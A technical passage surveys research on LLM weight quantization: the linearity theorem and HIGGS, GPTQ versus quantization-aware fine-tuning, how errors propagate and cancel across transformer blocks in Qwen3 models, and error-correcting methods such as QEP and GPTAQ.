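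The theorem also led to a quantization method, HIGGS. It applies a random Hadamard rotation to groups of 1,024 weights, which makes their values roughly normally distributed, then rounds these values to the grid with the lowest squared error for a normal distribution. The grid can have more than one dimension. For example, it can have 256 points in a plane, with each pair of values rounded to the nearest point. This takes 8 bits per pair, or 4 bits per weight.

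Malinovskii and colleagues quantized Llama 3.1 8B with grids of 9 to 4,096 points in one to five dimensions and compared the measured perplexity with the theorem's prediction. The prediction was close to the measurements above 3 bits per weight and diverged from them below that. The paper gives the theorem's working range as 3 to 8 bits.

The comparison tests the constants only as a group. After the rotation, the relative error depends almost entirely on the grid, so $t^2$ is nearly the same in every layer of a model that uses one grid throughout. The predicted increase is then $t^2$ times the sum of all the constants, so overestimates of some constants can cancel underestimates of others.

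The size of the error also explains why the prediction fails at low precision. For normally distributed weights, the best one-dimensional grid has a relative squared error of about 0.0095 at 4 bits, 0.035 at 3 bits and 0.12 at 2 bits. At 2 bits, the weights have moved by about a third of their own size, so the change is no longer small.

### Allocating bits among layers

Choosing a precision for each layer tests the individual constants more directly. If layer $l$ has $d_l$ weights and option $j$ uses $b_j$ bits and gives an error of $t_{l,j}^2$, the best allocation solves

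$$\min_{j_1,\dots,j_L} \sum_l \alpha_l\, t_{l,j_l}^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_l b_{j_l} d_l \le b_{\max} \sum_l d_l,$$

where $b_{\max}$ is the allowed average. Because the objective is a sum over layers, a standard solver finds the best allocation in seconds without testing any candidate model. The K-quant mixes address the same problem with hand-written rules.

The table compares allocated HIGGS with GPTQ and with a version of HIGGS that uses the same two-dimensional grid in every layer. In the allocated version, each layer could use a format with 2, 3, 4 or 8 bits.

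| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Bits per weight | WikiText-2 perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 16 | 5.61 | 65.4 |
| GPTQ | 3.25 | 7.13 | 58.4 |
| HIGGS, same grid everywhere | 3.25 | 7.11 | 57.6 |
| HIGGS, bits allocated | 3.25 | 6.39 | 61.6 |
| GPTQ | 4.02 | 6.24 | 63.0 |
| HIGGS, same grid everywhere | 4.02 | 6.02 | 63.3 |
| HIGGS, bits allocated | 4.00 | 5.91 | 63.9 |
| GPTQ | 4.25 | 5.92 | 64.1 |
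| HIGGS, same grid everywhere | 4.26 | 5.91 | 63.5 |
| HIGGS, bits allocated | 4.25 | 5.83 | 64.1 |

At 3.25 bits, allocation roughly halved the increase in perplexity, from 1.50 to 0.78. This is good evidence that the constants identify the layers that need more bits. The benefit shrank as precision rose, and at 4.25 bits, HIGGS with allocation had the same MMLU score as GPTQ.

HIGGS reached these results without calibration text. It estimated its constants from the KL divergence between the original and noisy models on 287,000 random tokens. Fitting the constants to perplexity on real text gave almost the same perplexity at 3.25 bits, 6.36 instead of 6.39.

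HIGGS and GPTQ also used different grids, so the results don't show that weight error is a better objective than layer output error. The two methods can be combined. On Llama 2 7B at about 3 bits, rounding to a HIGGS grid lowered GPTQ's perplexity from 5.78 to 5.56. The original model's perplexity was 5.12.

The theorem does not justify GPTQ either. Malinovskii and colleagues write that it has "no direct bearing" on the layer output error that GPTQ minimises. Jokar notes that layer output error matches weight error only when the inputs are equally strong and uncorrelated. The theorem also does not cover errors from rounding activations.

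### GPTQ against fine-tuning on the loss

Xu and colleagues compared GPTQ, which minimises the output error of each layer, with quantization-aware fine-tuning, which instead minimises the loss of the whole model. They quantized 11 models from the GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 families, the largest with 7 billion weights, to 8, 6, 4, 3 and 2 bits. Both methods used the same 128 examples from WikiText-2.

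Rounding has no useful gradient, so at each step the fine-tuning program computed the loss with rounded weights, then updated the unrounded weights as if rounding had left them unchanged. It made 1,024 updates, covering the examples eight times.

GPTQ lowered layer output error compared with round-to-nearest in every case, but it sometimes raised the model's loss. Fine-tuning left layer output error level or raised it, yet its loss was nearly always lower than GPTQ's, especially at 4 bits and below. Xu and colleagues concluded that minimising local error is of limited use at very low precision.

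The comparison with fine-tuning doesn't separate recovery of the original model from adaptation to the training text. Training on WikiText-2 can make a model better at predicting WikiText-2 without making it more like the original. That would lower the loss and could also raise the layer output error, which measures distance from the original layer's output. Repeats on C4 and LAMBADA gave the same pattern, so it isn't specific to one dataset, but they have the same weakness. Measuring KL divergence from the original model would have helped to distinguish the two effects. Fine-tuning also had some extra information, because Xu and colleagues chose its learning rate by the loss on a separate validation set.

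The cases where GPTQ did worse than round-to-nearest are stronger evidence, because neither method trains on the loss. They show that a lower output error in each layer doesn't guarantee a lower loss for the model.

How often this happens in practice is unclear. To keep the experiment simple, Xu and colleagues gave each weight matrix a single scale. In Llama 2 7B, about 17 million weights in one attention matrix share that scale, while common formats use one for every 32 to 128 weights. The study's 4-bit models may therefore have much larger errors than typical 4-bit downloads. With one scale per row, GPTQ clearly beat round-to-nearest on OPT-175B at 4 bits. The models are also old, and the results may not carry over to newer designs.

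### The loss basin

To explain the disagreement between local error and loss, Xu and colleagues moved OPT-125M's weights away from their original values in many random directions and measured the loss along each one. Near the original weights, the loss rose roughly with the square of the distance, and the curves for different directions were similar. Farther away, the loss levelled off at a high value. The low region forms a basin, and its radius is the distance at which the loss levels off.

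| Bits | Position of the round-to-nearest weights | Loss after GPTQ |
|---:|---|---|
| 8 and 6 | Inside the basin | Low |
| 4 | Near the edge | High |
| 3 and 2 | Outside | High |

GPTQ changes the weights in a direction in which the loss rises slowly at first. This gives it an advantage over round-to-nearest only while the quantized weights stay inside the basin. Outside the basin, GPTQ's loss is about as high as round-to-nearest's.

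Fine-tuning found weights that were slightly farther from the original than the round-to-nearest weights but had a much lower loss. For weights outside the basin, the loss rose and then fell along the straight line from the original weights, which suggests that the fine-tuned weights lie in a separate basin. At that distance, weight error no longer predicts loss either, because among the 3-bit and 2-bit versions, the weights closest to the original do not have the lowest loss.

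This account fits the measurements, but the measurements come from one small model. Random directions also show only the typical shape of the loss, and a space with 125 million dimensions could contain many directions in which the loss has a different shape.

### Reconciling the two results

The two papers tested different measures under different conditions.

| | Linearity theorem | Xu and colleagues |
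|---|---|---|
| Local measure | Weight error, with a constant for each layer | Layer output error, without such constants |
| Direction of the errors | Close to random after rotation | Chosen by GPTQ to preserve each layer's output |
| Shared scale | One for each group of 1,024 weights | One for each matrix |
| Where the measure stopped working | Below about 3 bits | Mainly at 4 bits and below |

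Inside the basin, the map of OPT-125M agrees with the theorem. For random directions, the loss depends mainly on the distance from the original weights and grows with its square. Both papers also find that this pattern fails when the errors are too large. It fails at different bit-widths because the size of the error depends on the scales, the grid and the distribution of the weights as well as the number of bits.

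GPTQ's errors are not random, so the theorem's constants don't apply to them. In the two-weight example from the GPTQ section, a fixed constant would predict about 60% more damage from GPTQ than from round-to-nearest, although GPTQ's output is much closer to the original. For small errors within one layer, output error is probably the better guide if the calibration text resembles the text users supply.

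Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that minimising output error on limited or unrepresentative calibration text can push weights away from their original values and make the model worse on other tasks. Low weight error offers some protection because it limits the output error on any input.

### A second-order estimate that was 1,500 times too small

*Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems to contradict the theorem even at 4 bits. They quantized Llama 3.2 1B with SqueezeLLM, a method that fits an unevenly spaced grid to the weights, and compared the measured increase in loss with the gradient and Hessian terms of the Taylor expansion.

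The loss rose by 0.100, but the gradient term predicted an increase of 0.0009 and the Hessian term a decrease of 0.00006. Hu and colleagues concluded that quantization had moved the weights outside the small region where a second-order expansion is accurate.

Their other measurements suggest a different explanation. They measured the loss after moving the weights only a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from the original to the quantized values. If the loss is quadratic, subtracting the gradient term from the change in loss and dividing by $\lambda^2$ should give the same number for every $\lambda$.

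| Fraction $\lambda$ | Measured rise in loss | Rise minus gradient term | Divided by $\lambda^2$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.0991 | 0.099 |
| 0.1 | 0.00100 | 0.00091 | 0.091 |
| 0.05 | 0.000273 | 0.000228 | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 0.0000181 | 0.0000092 | 0.092 |

The last column changes by less than 10% while the distance grows a hundredfold. The loss is therefore close to quadratic all the way to the 4-bit weights, as the theorem requires. The problem is the Hessian estimate, which is about 1,500 times too small and has the wrong sign.

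Hu and colleagues estimated the Hessian from gradients, using a Fisher information approximation. Their formula has a minus sign, so it can never predict an increase in loss. The usual version, as in *Align, Then Correct* (2026), is positive and averages the products of gradients over individual tokens, whereas theirs uses one gradient per text sample. If that gradient is an average over 2,048 tokens, much of the signal cancels before the multiplication, and the estimate can be too small by a factor of up to about 2,048. This is a plausible but unestablished explanation for the gap.

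In these measurements, the gradient accounts for less than 1% of the increase in loss at full quantization, 9% at a tenth of the distance from the original weights to the quantized ones, and about half at a hundredth. The theorem's assumption of a local minimum is therefore least accurate for very small errors, where the change in loss is negligible.

Hu and colleagues proposed estimating the increase in loss by adding up gradients at several points between the original and quantized weights. With 32 steps, the estimate was 0.1026, against a measured 0.1024. The method needs a quantized model to start from, so it can only improve an existing rounding. The researchers used it to select weights to keep at higher precision. For a 2-bit Llama 3.2 1B quantized with QTIP, this lowered perplexity from 18.67 to 16.01 and raised storage from 2.02 to 2.26 bits per weight.

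### Whether the effects of different layers add up

The theorem predicts that quantizing all layers together raises the loss by the sum of the increases from quantizing each one alone. Hu and colleagues also tested this, on the 16 transformer blocks of Llama 3.2 1B. The increases from quantizing each block separately add up to 0.093, while quantizing all of them together raised the loss by 0.100. The difference is evidence that layers depend on each other, as they concluded, but the sum is only 7% below the measured increase, so adding the separate effects is a good approximation for this model at 4 bits.

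Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FAMPWQ*, tested pairs of layers in LLaMA-7B at 3 bits. Quantizing layers 10 and 11 separately raised perplexity by 0.0084 and 0.0079, or 0.0163 in total, and quantizing them together also raised it by 0.0163. The sum matched the joint increase equally well for layers 5 and 25. The paper reports a discrepancy below 0.1%, although the rounded figures can confirm agreement only to within about 0.6%. Quantizing only two layers changed perplexity very little, so the test can't show what happens when all the layers contain errors.

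Stronger compression makes the interactions larger. *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (2026) compressed layers one after another and found that the total error was consistently larger than the sum of the separate errors. The paper replaces each matrix with the product of two smaller ones instead of rounding its weights, so its result is only indirect evidence about quantization.

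Adding up layer penalties can also lead to poor choices of precision. *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role* (2026) allocated bits among the blocks of GPT-2 by minimising a sum of estimated penalties. At an average of 3 bits, the allocation gave some blocks only 2 bits and did worse than using 3 bits everywhere. The estimates didn't reflect how steeply perplexity rises at 2 bits. At averages of 2.5 and 3.5 bits, where no uniform format exists, the allocation did better than interpolating between the neighbouring uniform models.

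## How errors grow and cancel across the layers of Qwen3-32B

In Llama 3.2 1B, the effect of quantizing blocks together was nearly the sum of the effects of quantizing each one separately. This is surprising because every block works on a hidden state that the earlier blocks have already changed.

There are strong reasons to expect errors to get worse from block to block. Each quantized block starts from an inexact hidden state and adds a new error by computing its update with rounded weights. Nonlinear steps can enlarge both errors, and the residual connection carries the total forward. If every block enlarged the inherited error by only 5%, an error from the first of 64 blocks would be about 22 times as large after the last.

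Chen and colleagues measured how errors change across the 64 blocks of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The errors grow, but far less than in an untrained network of the same design, partly because later blocks cancel some of the error from earlier ones.

### Adding errors that have a direction

The hidden-state error after block $\ell$ is the inherited error plus the error in the block's update, $\Delta u^{(\ell)}$, so its squared length is

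$$\|\Delta h^{(\ell)}\|^2 = \|\Delta h^{(\ell-1)}\|^2 + \|\Delta u^{(\ell)}\|^2 + 2\,\langle \Delta h^{(\ell-1)}, \Delta u^{(\ell)}\rangle.$$

This recurrence is exact. Its last term, the interaction, is positive when the new error points the same way as the inherited one, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they oppose each other.

The interaction makes a large difference over many blocks. Suppose that 64 blocks each add an error of length 1.

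| Direction of the new errors | Length of the final error |
|---|---:|
| All the same | 64 |
| Independent | √64 = 8 |
| Opposed enough to cancel half of the added squared error | √32 ≈ 5.7 |

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Independent errors would therefore give a total of about 8, and a total near 64 would require a process that keeps pushing the errors in the same direction.

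### Random and trained weights

Chen and colleagues compared the trained Qwen3-32B with ten copies that had random weights to separate the effect of training from the effect of rounding. They rounded the linear layers in every block to the 4-bit format NVFP4, using round-to-nearest.

Rounding changed the weights by almost the same amount in the trained network (9.48% of their length) as in the random ones (9.51%), or about 0.9% as a squared error. Yet the final hidden-state error was 5.5 times larger in the random networks, and 6.7 times larger relative to the hidden state. Across five models from the Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families, the relative error was 3.7 to 7.9 times larger with random weights than with trained ones.

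The random networks behaved like the independent case in the table. In every block, the interaction was at most 0.16% of the squared error the block added. The total error still grew faster than the square root of depth, because later blocks added larger errors.

In the trained network, the error each block added tended to oppose the error inherited from earlier blocks. Over the first 48 blocks, this cancelled 50.2% of the added squared error. But halving the squared error reduces the error itself by a factor of only 1.4, far less than 5.5, so the trained blocks must also add less error to begin with.

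The length of the hidden state matters too, since the same error does less harm to a longer vector. If $R^{(\ell)} = \|\Delta h^{(\ell)}\| / \|h^{(\ell)}\|$ is the relative error, its square changes in each block by

$$\underbrace{\frac{\|\Delta u^{(\ell)}\|^2 - \|u^{(\ell)}\|^2 (R^{(\ell-1)})^2}{\|h^{(\ell)}\|^2}}_{\text{added error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{2\langle \Delta h^{(\ell-1)}, \Delta u^{(\ell)}\rangle}{\|h^{(\ell)}\|^2}}_{\text{interaction}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{2\langle h^{(\ell-1)}, u^{(\ell)}\rangle}{\|h^{(\ell)}\|^2}\,(R^{(\ell-1)})^2}_{\text{lengthening}}.$$

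The added-error term is positive only if the update is less accurate, relative to its size, than the hidden state entering the block. The lengthening term reduces the relative error when the update points along the hidden state and so lengthens it. Over all 64 blocks of the trained network, the interaction term cancelled 63.4% of the added error and the lengthening term cancelled another 18.4%. In the random networks, the two terms together came to only 0.09%.

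Cancelling 81.8% of a squared error reduces the error's length by a factor of 2.3, so the rest of the 6.7-fold gap must again come from smaller additions of error.

### Where the cancellation comes from

The error in a block's update comes partly from its rounded weights and partly from its inexact input. Chen and colleagues separated the two by running each quantized block on both the original hidden state and the inexact one.

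The response to the inexact input and the direct effect of the rounded weights were similar in size, but the response accounted for 99.9% of the cancellation. The direct effect had no consistent direction relative to the inherited error. The cancellation therefore comes from the trained network rather than the rounding.

For example, suppose the inherited error is (1, 0), the rounded weights add (0, 0.5), and the block responds to the inherited error by adding (−0.3, 0). The total error is then (0.7, 0.5), with a squared length of 0.74. The squared length would be 1.25 without the response and 1.94 with a response of +0.3. Testing this block on correct inputs would give an error of length 0.5 in all three cases.

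This may also explain why the separate effects in Llama 3.2 1B nearly added up. The squared effects of the errors should roughly add if later blocks shrink each error in much the same way whether or not others are present, and if new rounding errors are unrelated to those carried over from earlier blocks.

The opposing response develops during training. In OLMo3-7B and two Pythia models, the interaction was close to zero at the start and mostly negative by the end. In Qwen3-32B, the update error pointed against the inherited error in 82.5% of blocks, but the update itself pointed along the hidden state in 65.6%, so the response doesn't simply come from updates undoing the hidden state. Patrawala and colleagues reported a related effect in 2025, finding that later layers of unquantized models partly cancel earlier layers' contributions. It is not known why training produces the response to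 errors, but Chen and colleagues suggest that randomness in training may be involved.

The choice of rounding method hardly affects the cancellation. On Qwen3-4B, the pattern of cancellation across blocks was nearly the same for round-to-nearest, GPTQ and AWQ. Any differences in quality between these methods must therefore come from how much error they add and how the output layer responds to the error that remains.

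Rounding activations produced a similar pattern. In Qwen3-32B, the KL divergence on C4 was 0.044 with 4-bit weights, 0.039 with 4-bit activations and 0.080 with both, which is close to the sum of the first two.

### Removing and reversing the cancellation

A negative interaction could accompany slow error growth without causing it. To test this, Chen and colleagues changed the direction but not the length of the update errors in blocks 17 to 48, where the cancellation was strongest. They recomputed each later block from the modified hidden state.

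| Change in blocks 17–48 | Final relative error, compared with normal quantization |
|---|---:|
| Update error turned perpendicular to the inherited error | 2.94 times |
| Opposing update errors reversed | 8.41 times |

The KL divergence also rose sharply in both cases. Removing the cancellation had a larger effect than the direct factor of 1.4 alone, because blocks that received a larger error also added more of their own. The added-error term grew 4.3-fold. On Qwen3-8B, removing the cancellation multiplied the squared relative error by 4.8, making the error about 2.2 times as long.

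The perpendicular version is the better guide to how much cancellation normally helps, because reversing the errors removes that help and also makes every correction add to the error. Both changes create hidden states that the quantized model would never produce and that later blocks may handle unusually badly. Even so, the results are good evidence that cancellation limits error growth.

### Why a 12-degree rotation changes the scores so little

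After the last block of Qwen3-32B, the remaining error is still 24.5% as long as the hidden state, averaged over three text sources. This error mostly changes the direction of the hidden state. After the final normalization, the input vector to the language-model head has rotated by 12.5 degrees on average, while its length has changed by only 3.7%.

The head computes the logit of token $k$ from that vector $h$ and the token's own row of weights $w_k$:

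$$z_k = \langle w_k, h\rangle = \|w_k\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta_k,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between them. A rotation of $h$ changes this angle only if it turns $h$ towards or away from $w_k$. In three dimensions, a random rotation often does. Here the vectors have 5,120 dimensions, and nearly all the directions in which $h$ can turn are sideways relative to any one token.

If $h$ rotates by an angle $\alpha$ in a random direction, the average change in $\theta_k$ is about

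$$\alpha\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi(d-1)}},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For $d = 5{,}120$, the change is about 90 times smaller than the rotation. Chen and colleagues measured an average change of 0.159 degrees, or 79 times smaller. Real errors don't have perfectly random directions, but the estimate is close.

The ratio of the new logit $\hat z_k$ to the old one is

$$\frac{\hat z_k}{z_k} = \rho\,(\cos\alpha + q_k \sin\alpha\,\tan\theta_k),$$

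where $\rho$ is the ratio of the two vectors' lengths and $q_k$ measures how far the rotation points towards token $k$, from −1 to 1. The factors $\rho$ and $\cos\alpha$ rescale all the logits equally and leave their order unchanged. The remaining part grows with $\tan\theta_k$. For a 12.5-degree rotation, its typical size is about 0.4% of the logit at an angle of 60 degrees and 2.8% at 85 degrees. Highly ranked tokens tend to have smaller angles, so their logits change less in relative terms.

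This gives the top token only limited protection. Probabilities depend on the absolute differences between logits, and the absolute change is proportional to $\sin\theta_k$, which is only 15% larger at 85 degrees than at 60. Two leading tokens with nearly equal logits can still swap places.

The softmax gives likely tokens additional protection. To a first approximation, a token's log-probability changes by

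$$\Delta \ln p_k \approx \Delta z_k - \sum_j p_j\,\Delta z_j.$$

If one token has a probability of 0.9 and its logit rises by 0.2 while the others stay the same, the average in the second term is 0.18. The token's log-probability then rises by 0.02, and every other token's falls by 0.18. Chen and colleagues found the smallest changes in log-probability among the top-ranked tokens. KL divergence weights each token's change by its original probability, so it also stays small.

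Because direction matters this much, a shorter final error isn't always better. Chen and colleagues cite LFQ, a method for quantizing the last block, whose developers found that a lower squared error in that block's output can make the token predictions worse.

### What changed in the output

The next-token results for Qwen3-32B were:

| Measure | C4 | WikiText-103 | GSM8K text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
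| Increase in loss | 0.019 | 0.034 | 0.040 |
| KL divergence | 0.045 | 0.090 | 0.079 |
| Positions where the top token changed | 10.7% | 12.7% | 8.3% |
| Original top ten tokens still in the top ten | 88.7% | 84.9% | 83.9% |

GSM8K text had the largest increase in loss but the fewest changes in the top token, so neither measure can replace the other.

Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points. Nearly all of that came from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, where accuracy fell from 72.85% to 70.48%. The other five scores moved by less than half a point, some up and some down. Each WinoGrande score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so even the WinoGrande drop could be due to chance.

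Accuracy can stay stable even when the top token changes often. These benchmarks compare the probabilities of a few fixed answers, so a change affects the result only if it alters which answer ranks first. Even then, answers that become correct can offset answers that become wrong.

The study compares single next-token predictions, with both models given the same preceding text at every position. For GSM8K, that text included the reference solution. The study therefore doesn't show how far the two models' own answers would diverge. Cancellation between blocks doesn't undo a token the model has already generated. If the top token changed independently at 10% of positions, only about one response in eight would match the original for its first 20 tokens.

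### Positions and texts where errors become extreme

Cancellation fails badly at a few positions. Chen and colleagues left a position out of their error-growth statistics if the lengths of the original and quantized hidden states differed by more than 50% at any depth. This excluded 0.28% of token positions across several models and text sources. The output results in the table above include all positions.

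Excluding these positions barely changes the average relative error, which is 0.147 without them and 0.148 with them, but it changes the estimated cancellation much more. On average across models and text sources, the interaction cancels 50.4% of the added error when they are excluded and 30.4% when they are included. The cancellation figures therefore describe typical positions. In the excluded cases, the output sometimes fails and sometimes hardly changes, so a large hidden-state error doesn't reliably indicate a wrong prediction either.

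Some kinds of text also produce larger errors throughout. In the later blocks of Qwen3-32B, relative error grew faster on GSM8K text than on C4. The updates were about equally long, but the hidden state was shorter on GSM8K, so each update and its error were larger relative to it. When Chen and colleagues rescaled the GSM8K updates from block 36 onwards to match the ratio of update length to hidden-state length on C4, the final squared relative error fell from 0.121 to 0.062.

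In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (2025), Chang, Zhang and colleagues studied which inputs are most at risk from quantization. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of that work, failures on particular inputs depend on the size of the hidden state, activations in late layers and the MLP gates. This fits the GSM8K result, where the length of the hidden state explained about half of the final squared error.

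### Why smaller models lose more

Model size affects both the initial size of errors and how they propagate through the layers. In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026), Zhou, Cao and colleagues quantized five Qwen3 models with GPTQ and measured how much of each model's accuracy above chance survived on nine benchmarks.

| Model | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 70.8% | 30.6% | 6.3% |
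| Qwen3-1.7B | 80.7% | 44.2% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.4% | 72.4% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 81.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98.1% | 87.9% | 8.4% |

To trace the difference at 3 bits, they split the squared relative error $E_\ell$ after each block into inherited and new parts:

$$E_\ell \approx G_\ell\,E_{\ell-1} + Q_\ell.$$

Here $Q_\ell$ is the error that the quantized block adds on a correct input. The gain $G_\ell$ is the factor by which the original block multiplies the relative size of an error in its input. In the previous study's terms, the gain includes both the block's response to the error and the lengthening of the hidden state.

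In the middle layers of the smaller models, the gain stayed above 1 over many blocks. In the larger models, it was mostly close to 1 or slightly below, apart from isolated peaks. The larger models also added less error in most blocks. Inherited error made up most of the total at every depth.

An error's final size depends on the product of all the later gains. If a block adds a squared relative error of 0.01 and the next ten blocks each have a gain of 1.1, the error grows to 0.026. With a gain of 0.9 in each of those ten blocks, an error of 0.02 shrinks to 0.007, so the error that started half as large ends up nearly four times as large.

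The recurrence leaves out any overlap between inherited and new errors, yet it closely reproduced the measured totals. This agrees with the finding that new rounding errors in Qwen3-32B have no consistent direction relative to the inherited error. The gains describe how smaller models amplify errors but don't explain why. Less training, fewer dimensions or less redundancy could all be responsible, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

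Another problem is that the gains use total error energy, which a few very large channels can dominate, so their exact values may reflect those outlier channels more than the rest. Zhou and colleagues checked whether hidden-state error ranks models of different sizes in the same order as their retained accuracy. The rankings agreed in 88% to 89% of pairs when error was measured by the typical channel, but in only 47.7%, no better than chance, when it was measured by total energy. The typical-channel measurements still support the broader conclusion, since both the new and the accumulated error were generally lower in larger models.

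Errors also persisted in older experiments on OPT models. Harma, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Interplay Between Sparsity and Quantization*, quantized one layer of OPT-2.7B at a time and left all later layers at full precision, so those layers passed on the existing error without adding their own. Relatively large errors from early layers stayed at about the same relative size to the end of the network, with small fluctuations.

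When Harma and colleagues compressed every layer of OPT-125M with 6-bit quantization and pruning, the absolute error in the MLP outputs grew with depth and peaked in the last layer. The two results are compatible, because even if each error persists without growing, the total grows as more blocks add their own errors.

### When the computation itself breaks down

Cancellation depends on the blocks still working roughly as they did in the original model. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied how this condition fails by testing Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions after GPTQ quantization to 4 and 2 bits.

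When the 4-bit model answered wrongly, the correct answer was usually still among its most probable tokens. Its attention patterns and MLP activations still resembled the original model's. At 2 bits, the correct answer ranked in the thousands, and the model mostly produced common words such as "the".

The researchers tested whether the rest of the network still worked by replacing one early hidden state in the quantized model with the corresponding state from the original. They chose the last token of the question's subject, where the model retrieves facts about that subject. The replacement substantially restored the correct answer's probability at 4 bits but had almost no effect at 2 bits, where the model couldn't use even a correct hidden state.

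The MLP's gates are part of the reason, since the sign of a gate's input largely determines whether its unit is active. At 2 bits, more than 30% of the gate inputs had the wrong sign, and only about a tenth of the most active units were the same as in the original model. An error this large changes which computation the block performs, so there is little reason to expect the block's response to oppose the error as before.

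Zhou and colleagues also found that the 2-bit error lay mostly in the same directions as the original signal, which they interpreted as direct interference. The collapse could equally explain this. If the original signal disappears from the quantized hidden state, then subtracting the original state from the quantized one must leave that signal with its sign reversed.

### When layer error is too low or too high a guide

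Layer output error overstates the final damage when later blocks partly cancel the error, when the hidden state grows more than the error does, or when the remaining change in the hidden state's direction has little effect on the likely tokens. All three conditions hold for most token positions in Qwen3-32B with 4-bit weights. Layer output error understates the damage when later blocks keep amplifying the error (gains above 1), as in the smaller Qwen3 models at 3 bits. It can also understate the damage on text unlike the calibration data, at the rare positions where cancellation fails, and at precisions low enough to disrupt the later blocks.

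Layer error is most reliable for comparing two ways of rounding the same layer. The later blocks are the same in both cases, so the option with the lower error is usually safer if the errors are small and have similar directions. Layer error is a weaker basis for deciding which layer needs more bits, because the same error can grow after one layer and shrink after another, and it is weaker still for comparing different models. QEP and related methods address part of the problem by accounting for the error inherited from earlier layers when they round each layer.

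## Quantizing with other layers in view: from QEP to YAQA

GPTQ and LDLQ do not correct errors from earlier layers or account for how later layers change the errors that rounding adds. Since 2025, several methods have addressed one or both of these gaps while still rounding one layer at a time. QEP and GPTAQ adjust a layer's weights to correct some of the error from earlier layers. GuidedQuant, KronQ and YAQA weight each error by its effect on the model's final output.

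### Correcting inherited error

GPTQ's target for each layer is $W\tilde X$, the original weights' output on inputs $\tilde X$ that earlier rounding has changed. Arai and Ichikawa (2025), in *Quantization Error Propagation*, use the original model's output $WX$, with the correct inputs $X$, as the target instead:

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \|WX - \hat W\tilde X\|_F^2.$$

Their method, QEP, first solves this problem without a grid. The best unrounded weights are

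$$W^* = W + W(X-\tilde X)\tilde X^\top(\tilde X\tilde X^\top)^{-1}.$$

Any layer-by-layer method, such as GPTQ or AWQ, can then round $W^*$ in place of $W$.

Suppose a layer has a single weight of 0.5, and its input should be 1.0 but has shrunk to 0.8. The original output is 0.5. GPTQ's target is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which preserves the error. QEP raises the weight to 0.625, which restores the output to 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5.

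In a real layer, the formula is a linear regression that predicts the missing part of the inputs, $X - \tilde X$, from the inexact inputs. QEP can therefore correct only the part of the inherited error that this regression can predict.

A regression can also fit accidents of the calibration text. The usual sample of 262,144 tokens provides 64 tokens for each of the 4,096 inputs of an attention matrix in Llama-2 7B, but only about 24 for each of the 11,008 inputs of the last MLP matrix. To limit this overfitting, QEP multiplies the correction by a strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

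$$W^*(\alpha) = W + \alpha\,W(X-\tilde X)\tilde X^\top(\tilde X\tilde X^\top)^{-1}.$$

The weights are unchanged at $\alpha = 0$ and fully corrected at $\alpha = 1$. Lowering $\alpha$ works like adding a penalty $\lambda\|W-\hat W\|_F^2$ for moving away from the original weights. In the one-weight example the two are exactly equivalent, and $\lambda = 0.64$ gives the same weight as $\alpha = 0.5$, which is 0.5625.

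Arai and Ichikawa set $\alpha$ to 0.5 almost everywhere. They set it to 0 for the MLP layers of Llama-2 70B, and this also saves computation. The table gives WikiText-2 perplexity for Llama-2 7B quantized with one scale per row of weights. The original model's perplexity is 5.47.

| Rounding method | 4-bit, without → with QEP | 3-bit, without → with QEP | 2-bit, without → with QEP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
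| Round-to-nearest | 6.12 → 6.02 | 539.9 → 17.3 | 17,784 → 97,153 |
| GPTQ | 6.08 → 5.93 | 10.9 → 7.9 | 13,051 → 7,214 |
| AWQ | 5.83 → 5.76 | 15.3 → 11.1 | 199,449 → 229,888 |
| QuIP | 8.43 → 5.75 | 12.0 → 6.2 | 65.6 → 12.0 |

QEP helps most at 3 bits, where the errors are large but the layers still work. At 2 bits it rescues only QuIP, which rotates the weights first. QuIP's gain at 4 bits may be partly due to a poor baseline, since QuIP without QEP did worse there than plain rounding.

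Arai and Ichikawa also prove that the full correction cannot increase the error at the network's output. Their proof discards every product of two weight errors, and they justify this with 8-bit rounding, where the errors are 1% to 10% of the size of the weights. At 2 bits the errors are several times larger, so the 2-bit failures don't contradict the theorem.

Lower perplexity did not always bring higher accuracy. With 4-bit GPTQ, QEP lowered the perplexity of Llama-2 7B, but average accuracy on three tasks fell from 68.2% to 68.0%. At 3 bits, accuracy rose from 63.7% to 65.5%.

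QEP was also less sensitive than GPTQ to the calibration text. When Arai and Ichikawa calibrated Llama-2 7B on the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text, and tested it on WikiText-2, GPTQ's perplexity was 0.07 higher than plain rounding's, while adding QEP to plain rounding lowered perplexity by 0.30. The comparison doesn't include QEP at full strength, so it can't show how much of this robustness comes from $\alpha$.

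### GPTAQ: the same target inside GPTQ

*GPTAQ* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same objective but builds the correction into GPTQ's column-by-column procedure. After rounding a column, GPTAQ adjusts the later columns as GPTQ does and makes a second adjustment to offset the output error caused by the rounded column's inexact input. The change takes about 20 lines of code and needs no gradients. For LLaMA-3 8B, it raised the quantization time from 0.2 to 0.3 GPU-hours.

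To separate the effects of the two adjustments, Li and colleagues tested LLaMA-3 8B with QuaRot's rotations and 4-bit weights and activations. The original model averages 74.3% on the six tasks.

| Adjustments | WikiText-2 perplexity | Mean accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (round-to-nearest) | 9.91 | 65.5% |
| For the layer's own rounding error (GPTQ) | 7.80 | 67.1% |
| For inherited error | 7.97 | 69.0% |
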